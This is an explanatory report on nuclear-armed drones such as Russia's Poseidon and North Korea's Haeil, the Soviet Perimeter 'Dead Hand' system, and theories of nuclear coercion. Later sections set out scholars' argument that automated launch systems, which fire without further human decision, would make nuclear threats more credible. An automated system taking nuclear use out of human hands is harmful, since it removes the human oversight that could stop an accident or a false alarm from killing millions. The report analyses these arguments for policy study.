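# Nuclear-Armed Drones as Instruments of Coercion, and the Risk of Escalation

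## What counts as a nuclear drone, and how nuclear threats work

A nuclear drone is an uncrewed vehicle that carries a nuclear warhead over a long journey, steering itself or following an operator's remote commands. Russia is testing one, the nuclear-powered underwater vehicle Poseidon, and North Korea says it has tested nuclear-capable underwater drones called Haeil. All nine nuclear-armed states are both modernizing their arsenals and investing in military artificial intelligence (AI), according to a June 2025 paper on nuclear escalation from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Ballistic missiles and crewed aircraft would still deliver most of their warheads. Drones are slower, but some designs are harder to track. Governments and scholars disagree about whether drones give their owners any new power to intimidate other states, especially those without nuclear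 weapons.

### Drones and cruise missiles

A nuclear drone is hard to define in a way that excludes cruise missiles, which are also uncrewed and steer themselves. A cruise missile flies on wings under jet power and corrects its course using onboard instruments, satellite signals or stored maps of the ground, and several states arm such missiles with nuclear warheads. Ballistic missiles are easier to exclude because their engines burn for only a few minutes, after which the warhead falls along an arc largely fixed by gravity. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for the same institute, lists China's CJ-10 cruise missile under "autonomy and swarm", beside uncrewed aircraft, an uncrewed surface vessel and underwater vehicles. The CJ-10 is dual-capable, meaning it can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an adversary tracking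 one in flight cannot tell which kind it carries.

The useful differences between these weapons are in the time from launch to arrival. A ballistic missile crosses from one continent to another in about half an hour, and a cruise missile flies for a few hours. An underwater vehicle with a nuclear reactor could stay out for days or weeks, while the crisis that prompted its launch worsens or eases. Launching a missile is, for practical purposes, the same act as attacking, but a government could send out a long-endurance drone on Monday and decide on Thursday whether to use it.

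A drone with long endurance can also wait near a port or coast until it receives an order or its instruments detect a preset condition. This lets its owner keep a warhead close to a city without committing to an attack. A submarine on patrol does something similar, but with a captain and crew aboard. The ability to wait does not clearly separate drones from missiles either, since newer versions of the US Navy's Tomahawk, a cruise missile that now carries only conventional warheads, can circle over an area and accept a new target by satellite.

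Recall means stopping, diverting or bringing back a weapon after launch. Bombers have always allowed this, but ballistic missiles do not. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), a newspaper article by a specialist in nuclear command, described American bombers still flying to the North Pole on simulated strikes against Russia, an exercise that only makes sense with an aircraft that can turn round. Whether a drone can be recalled depends on whether its owner can communicate with it. Seawater absorbs most radio signals, so an underwater drone running deep can receive only slow, low-frequency messages, and perhaps none. A drone that receives nothing is in effect a very slow missile. One that can receive orders is closer to a bomber without a crew, though an enemy may try to jam the link or send false orders over it. Recall makes an accident less likely, but it also gives the other side a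 reason to expect that the owner will lose its nerve and bring the weapon back.

### Three places for automation

Automation can enter at three points in the use of a nuclear weapon: navigation, the choice of target, and the decision to launch.

Navigation is the most ordinary of these. A vehicle that can navigate and complete its mission after launch without further human input has vehicle autonomy. For instance, officers might order a launch and enter the position of a naval base, and the vehicle would follow the seabed and steer around a fishing fleet to reach it. SIPRI gives Poseidon as an example, since it will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed.

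Suppose the same officers order the launch but enter no fixed position. They instruct the vehicle to attack the largest warship in a certain harbor, which its software identifies by comparing sonar echoes with stored profiles. A human has still ordered nuclear use, but no human has chosen exactly what the warhead will destroy. Software on land can also influence the choice of target before launch, for instance by ranking possible targets for a commander.

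Automating the decision to launch is different from making the weapon itself autonomous. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) defines it as building a computer system that, once someone has turned it on, could launch nuclear weapons without further human intervention. For example, in a crisis, officers could switch on a computer that monitors radiation and pressure sensors and transmits a firing signal when the readings match those of a nuclear attack. The weapons it fires could be old ballistic missiles with little or no autonomy.

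A state can have any of these without the others, and none of them strictly needs AI in the current sense. Engineers guided missiles with gyroscopes and wired sensors to alarms decades before machine learning was useful. Most public talk of "AI nuclear drones" treats all three as one thing. Someone who hears that Poseidon steers itself may then conclude that a computer could start a nuclear war, although self-steering has no bearing on who orders a launch. Conversely, the principle of human control, which holds that a person and not a machine decides on nuclear use, may be fully satisfied at launch and still leave open what the vehicle does over the following week.

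### A threat against a neighbor

Suppose a nuclear state and its smaller neighbor both claim an island. The neighbor has a garrison there. It has no nuclear weapons, but it has a defense treaty with a distant ally that does. The nuclear state wants to win without fighting, so it turns to coercion, the use of a threat to stop another state from acting or to make it act.

If a nuclear state warns a neighbor not to let an ally's warships into its main harbor, that is deterrence. If it demands that the neighbor withdraw its garrison from an island, that is compellence. Scholars generally regard compellence as harder, as Schwartz and Horowitz explain, because everyone can see that the target gave in, and leaders try to avoid the embarrassment. A neighbor that keeps the warships away can claim it never meant to invite them, but it has no similar excuse for bringing its soldiers home. Either kind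 of threat can promise punishment, such as destroying the harbor afterwards, or denial, such as sinking the warships before they can dock.

If the nuclear state threatens the harbor with a nuclear weapon, the neighbor has no reason to doubt that it can carry out the threat, but several reasons to doubt that it would. The threat's credibility is the neighbor's estimate of how likely the state is to carry it out. A state that used a nuclear weapon for the sake of an island could expect sanctions, a ruined reputation, and years of other countries arming against it. Its own leaders may have moral objections. Fallout might drift back over the border, a risk SIPRI raises for nuclear-armed states as close together as India and Pakistan. Reasons like these partly explain why the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whose work Schwartz and Horowitz review, found little evidence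 that nuclear weapons help a state with anything beyond self-defense.

Other scholars reply that a threat can work even if the target is unsure it will be carried out. The target may give way because it thinks the risk is too high. This allows for brinkmanship, in which a state deliberately raises the shared risk of nuclear war so that the other side gives way first.

The ally complicates the nuclear state's plan if it has a second strike, meaning nuclear forces that would survive an attack and could retaliate, such as missile submarines at sea. When both sides have a second strike, neither can hope to disarm the other, and a nuclear attack on either homeland risks the destruction of the attacker's own cities. The ally's treaty extends this protection to the neighbor. This is extended deterrence, a nuclear-armed country's promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons if necessary. Such promises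 can be hard to believe. As president of France, Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris". The neighbor therefore has to judge whether the nuclear state means its threat, and the nuclear state has to judge whether the ally means its promise. Doubt about the promise makes the threat easier to believe. Schwartz and Horowitz based their experiments on a similar case, a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warns the NATO countries against helping.

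Much of this stays the same if the nuclear state sends a nuclear drone to the waters off the neighbor's harbor, since it could already have destroyed the harbor sooner with a missile. But a weapon is now on its way, or in place, before anyone has attacked. The neighbor cannot tell whether the nuclear state has made a final decision to attack or is applying pressure. The ally must decide whether a drone that has hit nothing counts as an attack under the treaty. If the drone can also reach the ally's own ports, de Gaulle's question becomes more immediate.

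### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

A country can launch a second strike only if someone with the authority to order it survives. In the 1970s, Soviet designers began work on Perimeter, a system for use if an American attack killed the country's leaders or cut them off. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives the most careful account of its place in Soviet procedure. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. On warning of an attack, the leadership could send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for such an order without giving it. The same command authorized a reserve command post to order the launch itself if it confirmed that nuclear weapons had exploded and that the leadership and the central command post of the General Staff, the highest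 military body, were lost. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the sensors measured radiation, ground tremors and air pressure, and the system then checked for a working link to the leadership. If the link was dead, launch authority passed to an official in a protected bunker. If the official gave the order, command rockets would take off and broadcast the firing signal to the missile silos from the air. Blair describes a test of this last step on November 13, 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent the order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, and the rocket relayed it in flight to a long-range missile, which left its silo and flew toward Kamchatka.

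Sources disagree about how much the people in the bunker had to decide. Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study done under a Pentagon contract, includes interviews with two Soviet insiders who contradicted each other. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, said in December 1992 that light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger the launch, with no need for anyone to push a button. Asked about earthquakes, he said that the system was off and that the military would activate it only in a crisis. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said that he and his subordinates had designed the sensor trigger, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice and nobody ever put it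 into effect.

Documentary evidence favors Surikov. Podvig cites Soviet papers showing that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a "threatening period" while notifying the adversary. The idea lacked support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way. Perimeter most likely automated the detection of an attack and the transmission of the order, but someone still had to decide whether to give the order. Podvig cautions that it is unknown how much freedom the operators had to decide. The journalist David Hoffman likewise wrote in West Hawaii Today (2012) that a handful of duty officers in buried concrete spheres might have to choose whether to retaliate. He was writing about Valery Yarynich, the colonel who perfected Perimeter before the military put it on duty in 1985. Yarynich later called it stupid to have kept the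 system secret, since it could deter only an adversary that knew of it.

The United States met the same problem by giving more people the power to launch. Blair reports that American commanders had standing authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, notes that the commander of Russia's rocket forces confirmed in 2011 that the Soviet-era Perimeter system was still on duty. Its present capabilities are secret, and Ryabikhin treats reports that it now runs on AI software as unconfirmed. Perimeter differs from a nuclear drone because it automated steps leading up to the launch of ordinary nuclear-armed ballistic missiles, whereas a vehicle like Poseidon automates the journey after a human has ordered the launch.

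### Three views of nuclear drones

There are three views of what these weapons change. Some expect them to make nuclear threats more believable, because a weapon that is already at sea and hard to call back commits its owner more firmly than a speech does. Others see them as a way to retaliate if missile defenses can one day stop everything else, and doubt that a state able to destroy its neighbor's harbor in minutes gains much by threatening to do it in days. A third group worries most about losing control of a nuclear weapon that its owner cannot track, correct or stop as it moves through waters where the other side may find it. Some of this disagreement depends on questions that evidence could help answer. These include whether people back down more readily when a machine would carry out the threat, and whether the same is true of a drone that a human launches. They also include how well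 anyone can predict the damage from an underwater nuclear explosion, whether the owner can still communicate with the vehicle after launch, and what a government would do if it found one off its coast and could not know whether the decision to attack had already been made.

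## The nuclear drones in testing or service

Only Russia and North Korea say they are building nuclear drones, and nearly everything public about the vehicles comes from those two governments. Outsiders can check some of their claims using commercial satellite images of new submarines outside their construction halls and photographs taken from shore as the submarines leave port. But nobody has published independent measurements of any vehicle's speed or diving depth, or independent confirmation that any of them carries a working warhead.

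### Poseidon's disclosure and claimed performance

Poseidon became public in 2015, when Russian state television showed a slide about a system called Status-6 while covering a meeting between Vladimir Putin and military commanders. *Russia’s Status-6 Nuclear Submarine Drone (Poseidon)*, a briefing from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), describes the broadcast. The slide's label was "autonomous underwater vehicle", according to *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025), an article on the American defense news site TWZ. Putin presented the weapon on March 1, 2018, as one of six new arms. He justified it as an answer to American missile defenses and to the US withdrawal from the treaty that had limited them, according to Liang and Karamitsu's *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (2025).

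According to the 2018 description, Poseidon would combine great depth, intercontinental range, high speed and low noise. It would carry either conventional or nuclear warheads for use against aircraft carrier groups, coastal defenses and infrastructure, Kommersant's *ВМФ России получил носитель для подводного дрона «Посейдон»* reports. If the conventional version exists, a navy that found a Poseidon off its coast could not tell which warhead it carried, just as a radar operator cannot tell with a dual-capable cruise missile. Naval analyst H I Sutton considers it unknown whether Russia intends the weapon for military or civilian targets, according to Navy Leaders' *Russia claims nuclear underwater drone test success*.

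The published figures are inconsistent. TWZ repeats Russian media reports of a vehicle about 20 meters long and 1.8 meters across that weighs 110 tons, while The Barents Observer's *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* gives a length of 24 meters. A cylinder 20 meters long and 1.8 meters across displaces a little over 50 tons of seawater, about half the reported weight. Torpedoes are often denser than water, but not usually by that much, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

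The drone's speed is even less certain. Kommersant gives up to 200 kilometers per hour, and TWZ suspects that a similar claim of 100 knots is exaggerated. The Polish aviation and defense publisher Altair attributes a much lower figure to the Russians, 56 knots, or about 104 kilometers per hour. Most sources put the range at about 10,000 kilometers and the maximum depth at about 1,000 meters. Covering that range would take about two days at the higher speed and four at the lower. The higher speed is also hard to reconcile with the promise of low noise, because a large body moving that fast through water is loud. Estimates of the warhead's yield range from two megatons to several dozen.

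### What Russia says it has tested

Russia has a history of announcing too early that tests are finished. In February 2019 Putin announced that underwater tests of Poseidon were complete and that factory trials would follow in the summer, according to Natalucci's *Russia completes testing of 'Poseidon' thermonuclear torpedo*, published by Janes. More tests followed. In the summer of 2021 satellite images appeared to show a test vehicle, or a dummy of similar size, aboard a support ship at Severodvinsk on the White Sea. In January 2023 a Russian state news agency reported that the submarine Belgorod had launched mock-ups, probably without starting any reactor. Days later the same agency reported that a first batch of Poseidons was ready and that Belgorod would receive it "soon". The second report also described the reactor trials as complete, according to TWZ, which has compiled these episodes.

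On October 29, 2025, at a military hospital in Moscow, Putin announced that Russia had tested its nuclear-armed underwater drone the day before. He said that a booster motor had launched the drone from its carrier submarine and that it had then run on its own reactor for an unspecified time, and he called the combination a first. According to AM 590 The Answer's *Putin says Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone was tested successfully*, he also said that the reactor was 100 times smaller than a submarine's, but gave no location or other details. The state agency TASS quotes him calling the trial "one more test", which fits a series of partial trials. Barton and Plunkett (2025), in *Russia launches submarine Khabarovsk made for robotic systems*, treat the test simply as a separation trial, in which a weapon leaves its submarine.

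No outsider has confirmed the announced test. TWZ found few of the usual signs of one, such as support ships and NATO surveillance aircraft. The best lead came from Thord Are Iversen, an analyst who spotted six unidentified ships that day off the eastern coast of Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago, well away from civilian routes. He called the finding preliminary, and Russia has used the area for many other weapons tests. If the announcement is accurate, Russia has a small reactor that works at sea in a vehicle fired from a submarine, which is a real achievement. But a run of unstated length is weak evidence that the vehicle could cross an ocean and find a harbor.

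The independent Russian outlet The Insider goes further in *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* (2026), arguing that nobody could test Poseidon as a complete weapon without risking an environmental disaster, and that nothing confirms it exists as a finished weapon. The first point holds for a live warhead, but Russia could still send a Poseidon with a dummy warhead on a long voyage. It would then have to recover a used reactor, which it has not so far claimed to have done.

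### The submarines that carry it

Belgorod is the only Poseidon carrier that the Russian navy has definitely accepted. The shipyard rebuilt an unfinished cruise missile submarine into a vessel about 184 meters long and handed it over in July 2022. TWZ reports that it can hold six Poseidons, while The Insider reports four. Belgorod can also carry a deep-diving minisubmarine and other underwater craft, and Western analysts associate it with operations around seabed cables and sensors. A sighting of Belgorod at sea is therefore poor evidence that it is carrying a Poseidon.

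Khabarovsk is smaller and closer to a purpose-built carrier. Workers laid it down in July 2014, a year before the television slide appeared, and the navy originally expected it in 2020. The defense ministry announced its launch on November 1, 2025, and described its future weapons as "robotic systems of various types". Official pictures showed only the stern. Barton and Plunkett then used satellite images to measure the boat at about 136 meters, although a tarpaulin hid the bow. Their measurement is better evidence than the 113 meters in Militarnyi's *Russia Launches Khabarovsk Nuclear Submarine*, which comes from unconfirmed Russian sources. In Covert Shores' *Russia Finally Launches The Poseidon Armed Submarine Khabarovsk*, Sutton estimated a similar 135 meters. He thinks the boat shares its propulsion with the Borei-A missile submarines, and he attributes the long delay to the COVID-19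 pandemic and probably also to design changes and the war in Ukraine.

The submarine Khabarovsk first went to sea on August 16, 2026, according to Russian military blogs cited by The Barents Observer. Neither the shipyard nor state media announced the voyage, but it is fairly well established. A photograph dated August 17 circulated on social media, and Sutton also reported the start of trials in Covert Shores' *Russian Poseidon-Carrier Submarine Khabarovsk Starts Sea Trials*. The boat reportedly has six launch tubes, though that number is not well established. The Insider expects it to join the Pacific Fleet in Kamchatka, possibly in 2027, and The Barents Observer reports that Russia is building a facility for Poseidon there.

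Russia has not published the number of Poseidons it plans to build. The Barents Observer describes Khabarovsk as the first of three boats. Construction of the second, Orenburg, began in 2025, and it is unclear whether work on the third has started. If each of the three carries six Poseidons and Belgorod carries four to six, the four submarines could carry 22 to 24 in total. Other accounts differ, and Militarnyi mentions a separate class of carriers that Russia meant to bring into service between 2028 and 2035, with no sign of progress.

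### Is Poseidon on duty?

Some 2026 reports describe Poseidon as already in service, but their evidence is about its carrier submarines. On July 26, 2026, Admiral Alexander Moiseyev, the head of the Russian navy, said on the television channel Zvezda that the fleet already had a carrier for the weapon. The next day InoSMI, a Russian state outlet that translates foreign articles, published one from Military Watch Magazine, *Россия достала козырь* (2026), under a headline announcing that the new nuclear drone had gone on combat duty. The article's only evidence is Moiseyev's remark. In May, *Russia deploys Poseidon nuclear torpedoes and Satan II ICBMs* (Aris, 2026) had similarly announced a deployment in its headline but described the launch of the submarine Khabarovsk.

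It isn't certain which submarine Moiseyev meant. *Главком Моисеев*, a report by the Russian television channel TVC, named Khabarovsk, which did not leave harbor until three weeks later. Belgorod, in the fleet since 2022, fits his words better.

The reports of continued testing are more specific. According to Lenta.ru's *Стало известно о «всесторонних испытаниях» ядерного «Посейдона» в России* (2026), published on October 29, the military analyst Dmitry Kornev told the newspaper Izvestia that Poseidon would go through comprehensive trials aboard Belgorod before it reached combat units. Izvestia expected the navy to receive Khabarovsk within a year or two. However, the headline of Izvestia's own article, Gorbunov's *Под шум боя* (2026), is about the navy having gained a new underwater weapon, which suggests that Poseidon is already in service.

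Kornev is a commentator, not an official, but Putin's account is consistent with his. According to News.ru's *Главком ВМФ раскрыл новые детали о российском «Посейдоне»*, Putin told the commander of the rocket forces, Sergei Karakayev, that Poseidon was in the final stage of development and should go on combat duty soon. He probably said this on May 12, 2026, when Karakayev briefed him on a missile test described in *Russia plans first Sarmat ICBM regiment by end of 2026* (Fiorenza, 2026). An independent count also supports this. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia has about 4,400 usable warheads, and its table, *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), does not list Poseidon.

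Poseidon is most likely still in trials, and only one submarine can launch it. It could plausibly enter service before 2030 if Khabarovsk joins the fleet by 2028 and the trials aboard Belgorod go well. That date is inferred from Khabarovsk's schedule, since neither Putin nor Kornev gave one. Putin's other 2018 weapons are a reason for caution. Avangard, a hypersonic glider, entered service in 2019, but Sarmat, a ballistic missile with a more traditional design than Poseidon's, is more than eight years late. In an emergency Russia might still send out a prototype with a warhead, though it would have little reason to be confident that the weapon would work.

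### North Korea's Haeil

North Korea announced Haeil, whose name means "tsunami", on March 24, 2023. NK News reported that the state news agency, KCNA, described a weapon meant to enter enemy waters undetected and explode, destroying naval strike groups and major ports with a radioactive wave. Rahmat (2023), in *North Korea conducts test of 'underwater nuclear strategic weapon'*, reports North Korea's claim that in the first test the drone began its run off Riwon County on the east coast on March 21 and traveled for 59 hours and 12 minutes at depths of 80 to 150 meters before striking a simulated target. KCNA said that development had begun in 2012 and that the ruling party's political bureau had learned of it in confidence at the 2021 party congress.

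KCNA announced two more tests within weeks. It claimed that a drone traveled about 600 kilometers in just over 41 hours in late March, and that a model called Haeil-2 traveled 1,000 kilometers in about 71 hours in early April. Both would have averaged a little over 14 kilometers per hour, less than a tenth of the top speed claimed for Poseidon. A range of 1,000 kilometers would put South Korean ports and some Japanese ones within reach after up to three days of travel. On January 19, 2024, KCNA reported a test of another version, Haeil-5-23, which it described as a response to naval exercises by the United States, South Korea and Japan. It gave no distance, depth or duration.

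South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff said in March 2023 that North Korea did appear to be developing an uncrewed underwater vehicle, but that the work was at an early stage and the North's announcements were probably exaggerated or fabricated. The South Korean government has its own reasons to play the weapon down. The vehicle itself is believable because its speeds are modest, and many navies could build a large, slow, battery-driven torpedo. It is harder to navigate accurately over three days and to build a warhead that survives the trip.

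Daily NK, a Seoul-based outlet with sources inside North Korea, later cited a single unnamed military source as saying that the party's Central Military Commission had ordered some East Sea Fleet squadrons to operate Haeil on a trial basis. A weapons laboratory reportedly began working with naval units on August 27, though the article does not give the year. The source described a torpedo-shaped vehicle about 13 meters long and 1.5 meters in diameter. Preparations included choosing and training staff, surveying sea lanes and upgrading charging facilities. The charging facilities suggest that the vehicle runs on batteries.

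The same source said that the trials would still have to settle Haeil's technical specifications and whether it will carry a nuclear warhead. North Korean experts reportedly want more testing and improvement before the drone reaches front-line units, and the leadership worries about reliability, safety and environmental risks. These admissions make the account more believable than a boast would be, but it still comes from one person. The evidence supports describing Haeil as nuclear-capable at most. Nothing public from 2026 shows that it has moved past trials or that North Korea has tested it again.

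### Burevestnik, a borderline case

Burevestnik is a Russian cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor instead of jet fuel. The reactor heats the air that pushes the missile forward, so its range depends on how long the machinery lasts, not on how much fuel it carries. On October 26, 2025, General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, told Putin that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometers in 15 hours on October 21. That is an average of about 930 kilometers per hour, close to the speed of an airliner.

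With a flight of 15 hours, Burevestnik falls between an ordinary cruise missile and Poseidon in endurance, and in principle it could circle while leaders negotiated. Whether Russia intends this is unknown. Putin said after the test that the armed forces still had to work out how to use the missile and build the infrastructure for it. Kristensen and colleagues list it among ground-launched cruise missiles, and it makes sense to treat it as one until Russia shows that the missile can wait or receive new orders in flight.

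One of its prototypes exploded in August 2019 on an offshore platform at the Nyonoksa test site, killing five scientists, according to Liang and Karamitsu. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces* in the Stockholm institute's yearbook, mention several catastrophic failures before the 2025 flight and judge that deployment is probably still several years away. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* gives 2028 as the expected year of deployment and counts no warheads for it. In 2024, the satellite analyst Decker Eveleth identified a possible launch site beside a warhead storage facility at Vologda, nearly 500 kilometers from Moscow. His identification remains unconfirmed, but a launch site would be expensive to build for a weapon meant only for propaganda.

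### Other nuclear-armed states

No other state has announced a nuclear drone. The American programs that Kristensen and Korda list are a new land-based ballistic missile, a new missile submarine, the B-21 bomber, new bombs and a nuclear sea-launched cruise missile. For the purposes of this report, the cruise missile is no different from older ones. The B-21 comes closest to being an exception, because the US Air Force has described it as an aircraft that could fly with or without a crew. The Air Force has announced no plan to fly it on nuclear missions without a crew. General Robin Rand, then in charge of the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, told Congress in 2016 that he wanted a human aboard, especially for nuclear missions.

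China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country and is developing a new missile submarine and a new strategic bomber. Its September 2025 military parade included large uncrewed submarines and new nuclear missiles, but they appeared in separate formations, and Beijing did not present the submarines as nuclear weapons. Saalman's survey lists Chinese underwater vehicles under autonomy, which is not evidence that any of them has a nuclear role. Britain plans to return to the airborne nuclear mission by buying 12 piloted American F-35A jets. No public statement or test points to a nuclear drone in France, India, Pakistan or Israel. A Chinese or Israeli program could stay hidden longer than an American one, which would need money from Congress.

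### Navigation, and whether AI plays any part

Russia has never described how Poseidon navigates. The word "autonomous" on the 2015 slide could mean anything from following a preset route to selecting its own target. The vehicle must have some autonomy, since it would run too deep for satellite signals. It would probably carry an inertial navigation system, which calculates its position by adding up its movements from a known starting point. Small errors build up over many hours, but the vehicle can correct them by measuring the depth of the seabed with sonar and matching the readings to a stored map, much as a cruise missile does over land.

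That would be enough for an attack on a port, where a nuclear warhead makes up for an error of a few hundred meters, but not for an attack on an aircraft carrier, which can move more than a thousand kilometers in a day. The 2018 description of Poseidon and the first announcement of Haeil both list naval groups as targets. To hit one after a long journey, the drone would have to recognize ships by itself or receive fresh coordinates on the way. Neither government has shown that its drone can do either. The claims may be exaggerated, or crews may intend to launch from nearby.

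Finding ships is also the task for which machine learning would be most useful, but no source shows that Poseidon, Haeil or Burevestnik uses it. Gerasimov said that Burevestnik completed all "prescribed" maneuvers, which suggests that its route was chosen before takeoff. KCNA claimed only that Haeil's first test had confirmed its navigation. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI in nuclear command systems mainly does supporting work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring, rather than making launch decisions.

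No source connects these vehicles with automated launch either. In Russia, only Putin, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff are believed to hold the briefcases used to authorize nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues report that an order from Putin needs the signature of one of the other two. There is no sign that Poseidon would be exempt from this procedure, and a submarine crew would still have to fire it.

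The table summarizes the record as of late October 2026. "Official" marks a government's claim, "observed" marks something outsiders saw, and "estimate" marks a judgment by analysts or an unofficial source.

| | Poseidon (Russia) | Haeil (North Korea) | Burevestnik (Russia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Nuclear-powered underwater drone | Underwater drone, probably battery-powered (estimate) | Nuclear-powered cruise missile; borderline case |
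| Size | 20–24 m long (estimate) | 13 m long, 1.5 m across (estimate, one unnamed source) | No agreed public figure |
| Range | About 10,000 km (estimate) | 1,000 km (official) | 14,000 km (official) |
| Speed | 104–200 km/h (estimates) | About 14 km/h, worked out from official figures | About 930 km/h, worked out from official figures |
| Depth | About 1,000 m (estimate) | 80–150 m in a test (official) | Not applicable |
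| Main test claim | Submarine launch and reactor run of unstated length, October 28, 2025 (official) | 71 hours under water, April 2023 (official) | 15-hour flight, October 21, 2025 (official) |
| Outside evidence | Carrier submarines (observed); no confirmed test of the vehicle | South Korea saw signs of development but doubted the claims (official) | Possible launch site in satellite images (estimate) |
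| Status | In trials; one carrier in the navy, a second on sea trials | Trial operation reported (estimate, one unnamed source) | Not deployed; expected in 2028 (estimate) |
| Onboard autonomy | "Autonomous" (official); method unknown | Navigation test claimed (official); method unknown | Flew "prescribed" maneuvers (official) |
| Evidence of AI on board | None public | None public | None public |

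## The case that nuclear drones would make threats more believable

The target of a nuclear threat usually has good reason to doubt it, because a strike would do the attacker more harm than winning the dispute is worth. Schwartz and Horowitz give the example of Vietnam, where the United States fought a long war against an opponent without nuclear weapons and never used its own. They also quote the political scientist Robert Pape, who wrote that nuclear weapons can almost always inflict more pain than a victim can bear. Hardly anyone disputes that, but the coercer must also persuade the target that it would choose to inflict the pain.

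The case for nuclear drones as instruments of coercion is that they make a leader's choice to start a nuclear war matter less. A leader who has already sent a nuclear-armed drone to sea may not need to make that choice deliberately later, because doing nothing may be enough for the attack to go ahead.

### Leaving something to chance

The argument goes back to Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about nuclear bargaining in the 1960s. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes a "threat that leaves something to chance". Schwartz and Horowitz retell his example of two mountain climbers roped together. One wants something from the other and threatens to jump, but the threat is hard to believe because jumping would kill them both. He can instead walk toward the edge or lift one foot off the rock. He hasn't chosen to fall and doesn't want to, but he has made a fall more likely,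 and the other climber may give in to get him to step back.

A government that would never order a nuclear attack over an island might still be willing to run a small risk of one. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling called this kind of contest a "competition in risk taking". The side that can stand more risk wins. Some scholars, such as Matthew Kroenig, think this tends to be the side with more warheads, because it would suffer less in a war, but others question the evidence.

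Schwartz and Horowitz also credit Schelling with a second image, from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. One driver throws his steering wheel out of the car. Because he can no longer swerve, the other driver has to do so to avoid a crash.

The climber and the driver work differently, though people often treat them as the same idea. The climber can still step back and offers to do so in return for a concession, while the driver wins by giving up his ability to turn. The driver's tactic works only if the other driver sees him throw the wheel away, still has time to turn, and has not thrown away his own.

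Governments have several other ways to make nuclear threats more believable. They can authorize lower-ranking officers to launch, as American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in some circumstances. They can put forces on hair-trigger alert, which makes an accident more likely, or make a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon. A leader can also try to seem mad enough to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz object that with all of these, barring a mechanical failure, somebody still has to decide to launch, so the target can keep hoping that this person will refuse.

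### Handing the decision to a machine

Their answer is automated launch. In the automated version of their Estonian case, Russia's launch system will fire by itself if its sensors detect a NATO intervention. The program does not take NATO's retaliation into account unless someone has designed it to. NATO therefore has to judge whether the system works and whether anyone will switch it off in time, rather than whether the Russian president would risk Moscow for Tallinn.

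NATO could also learn something about the Russian leader's determination from the decision to switch on such a system, even if it doubted the system itself. Switching it on is frightening, and a leader who cared only a little about Estonia probably wouldn't do it.

Schwartz and Horowitz claim that automation removes more human choice than the older methods do, but not all of it. People have to design and activate the system, and they might be able to override it. Schwartz and Horowitz's own surveys of British politicians and the British public give the claim some support, though unevenly.

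Schwartz and Horowitz also think that a threat should be explicit. They cite Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023), whose surveys found that Americans punish a leader who abandons an explicit nuclear threat but not one who abandons a vague one. This probably applies less to Russia, where Putin has little to fear from voters. Vague threats may also be enough. Schwartz and Horowitz report that the mainstream view in China is that Russia's largely ambiguous nuclear signals have already deterred the West from escalating in Ukraine. If that's right, Russia has less need of nuclear drones to make its threats believable.

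Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, concede that a state would also struggle to prove that its automated launch system was real. It could hardly show an enemy the source code, since the enemy might find a flaw in it. It would have a reason to bluff, because claiming a system it had never built could frighten the enemy without the danger of having one. But they argue that recent progress in AI makes the claim technically plausible, and that an autocrat who distrusts his generals might well prefer a machine. Spies or intercepted messages might settle the question. Their best argument is that the target doesn't need to be sure. If NATO thought there was a one in ten chance that the system was real, and that a real one would certainly fire, it would face a 10% chance of nuclear attack, which is a high risk to accept for the sake of a principle.

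### A drone already in the water

Schwartz and Horowitz's argument does not apply directly to Poseidon, because a human crew would still launch it. William Alberque, a former arms control official for NATO and the US government, describes a version that does fit. Matt Oliver quoted him in an August 2026 Telegraph article, which InoSMI translated into Russian. In Alberque's scenario, Russia launches Poseidons at the start of a crisis, then announces that they are in the water and that it will hit American submarine bases if the United States intervenes. The aim is to separate the United States from its European allies. Alberque adds that a crew could launch the weapon weeks ahead, and that it could lie in wait before striking.

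An ordinary missile threat depends on Washington believing that Russia will do something terrible later. By sending nuclear drones near the American coast, Russia has already taken a step that is alarming in itself, and it has accepted some danger of its own, since an accident there could bring retaliation. The risk also builds over days or weeks, which leaves time to negotiate. This is much closer to the climber edging along the cliff than anything a missile force can do.

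How far launching the drone would commit Moscow to an attack depends on the drone's instructions, and Russia has never said what these would be. In the simplest arrangement, the drone would wait offshore for an order to attack. Moscow would still have to give that order, so others could still doubt that it would. Deploying it would also add the danger of an accident or a false signal, and the other side may find the drone.

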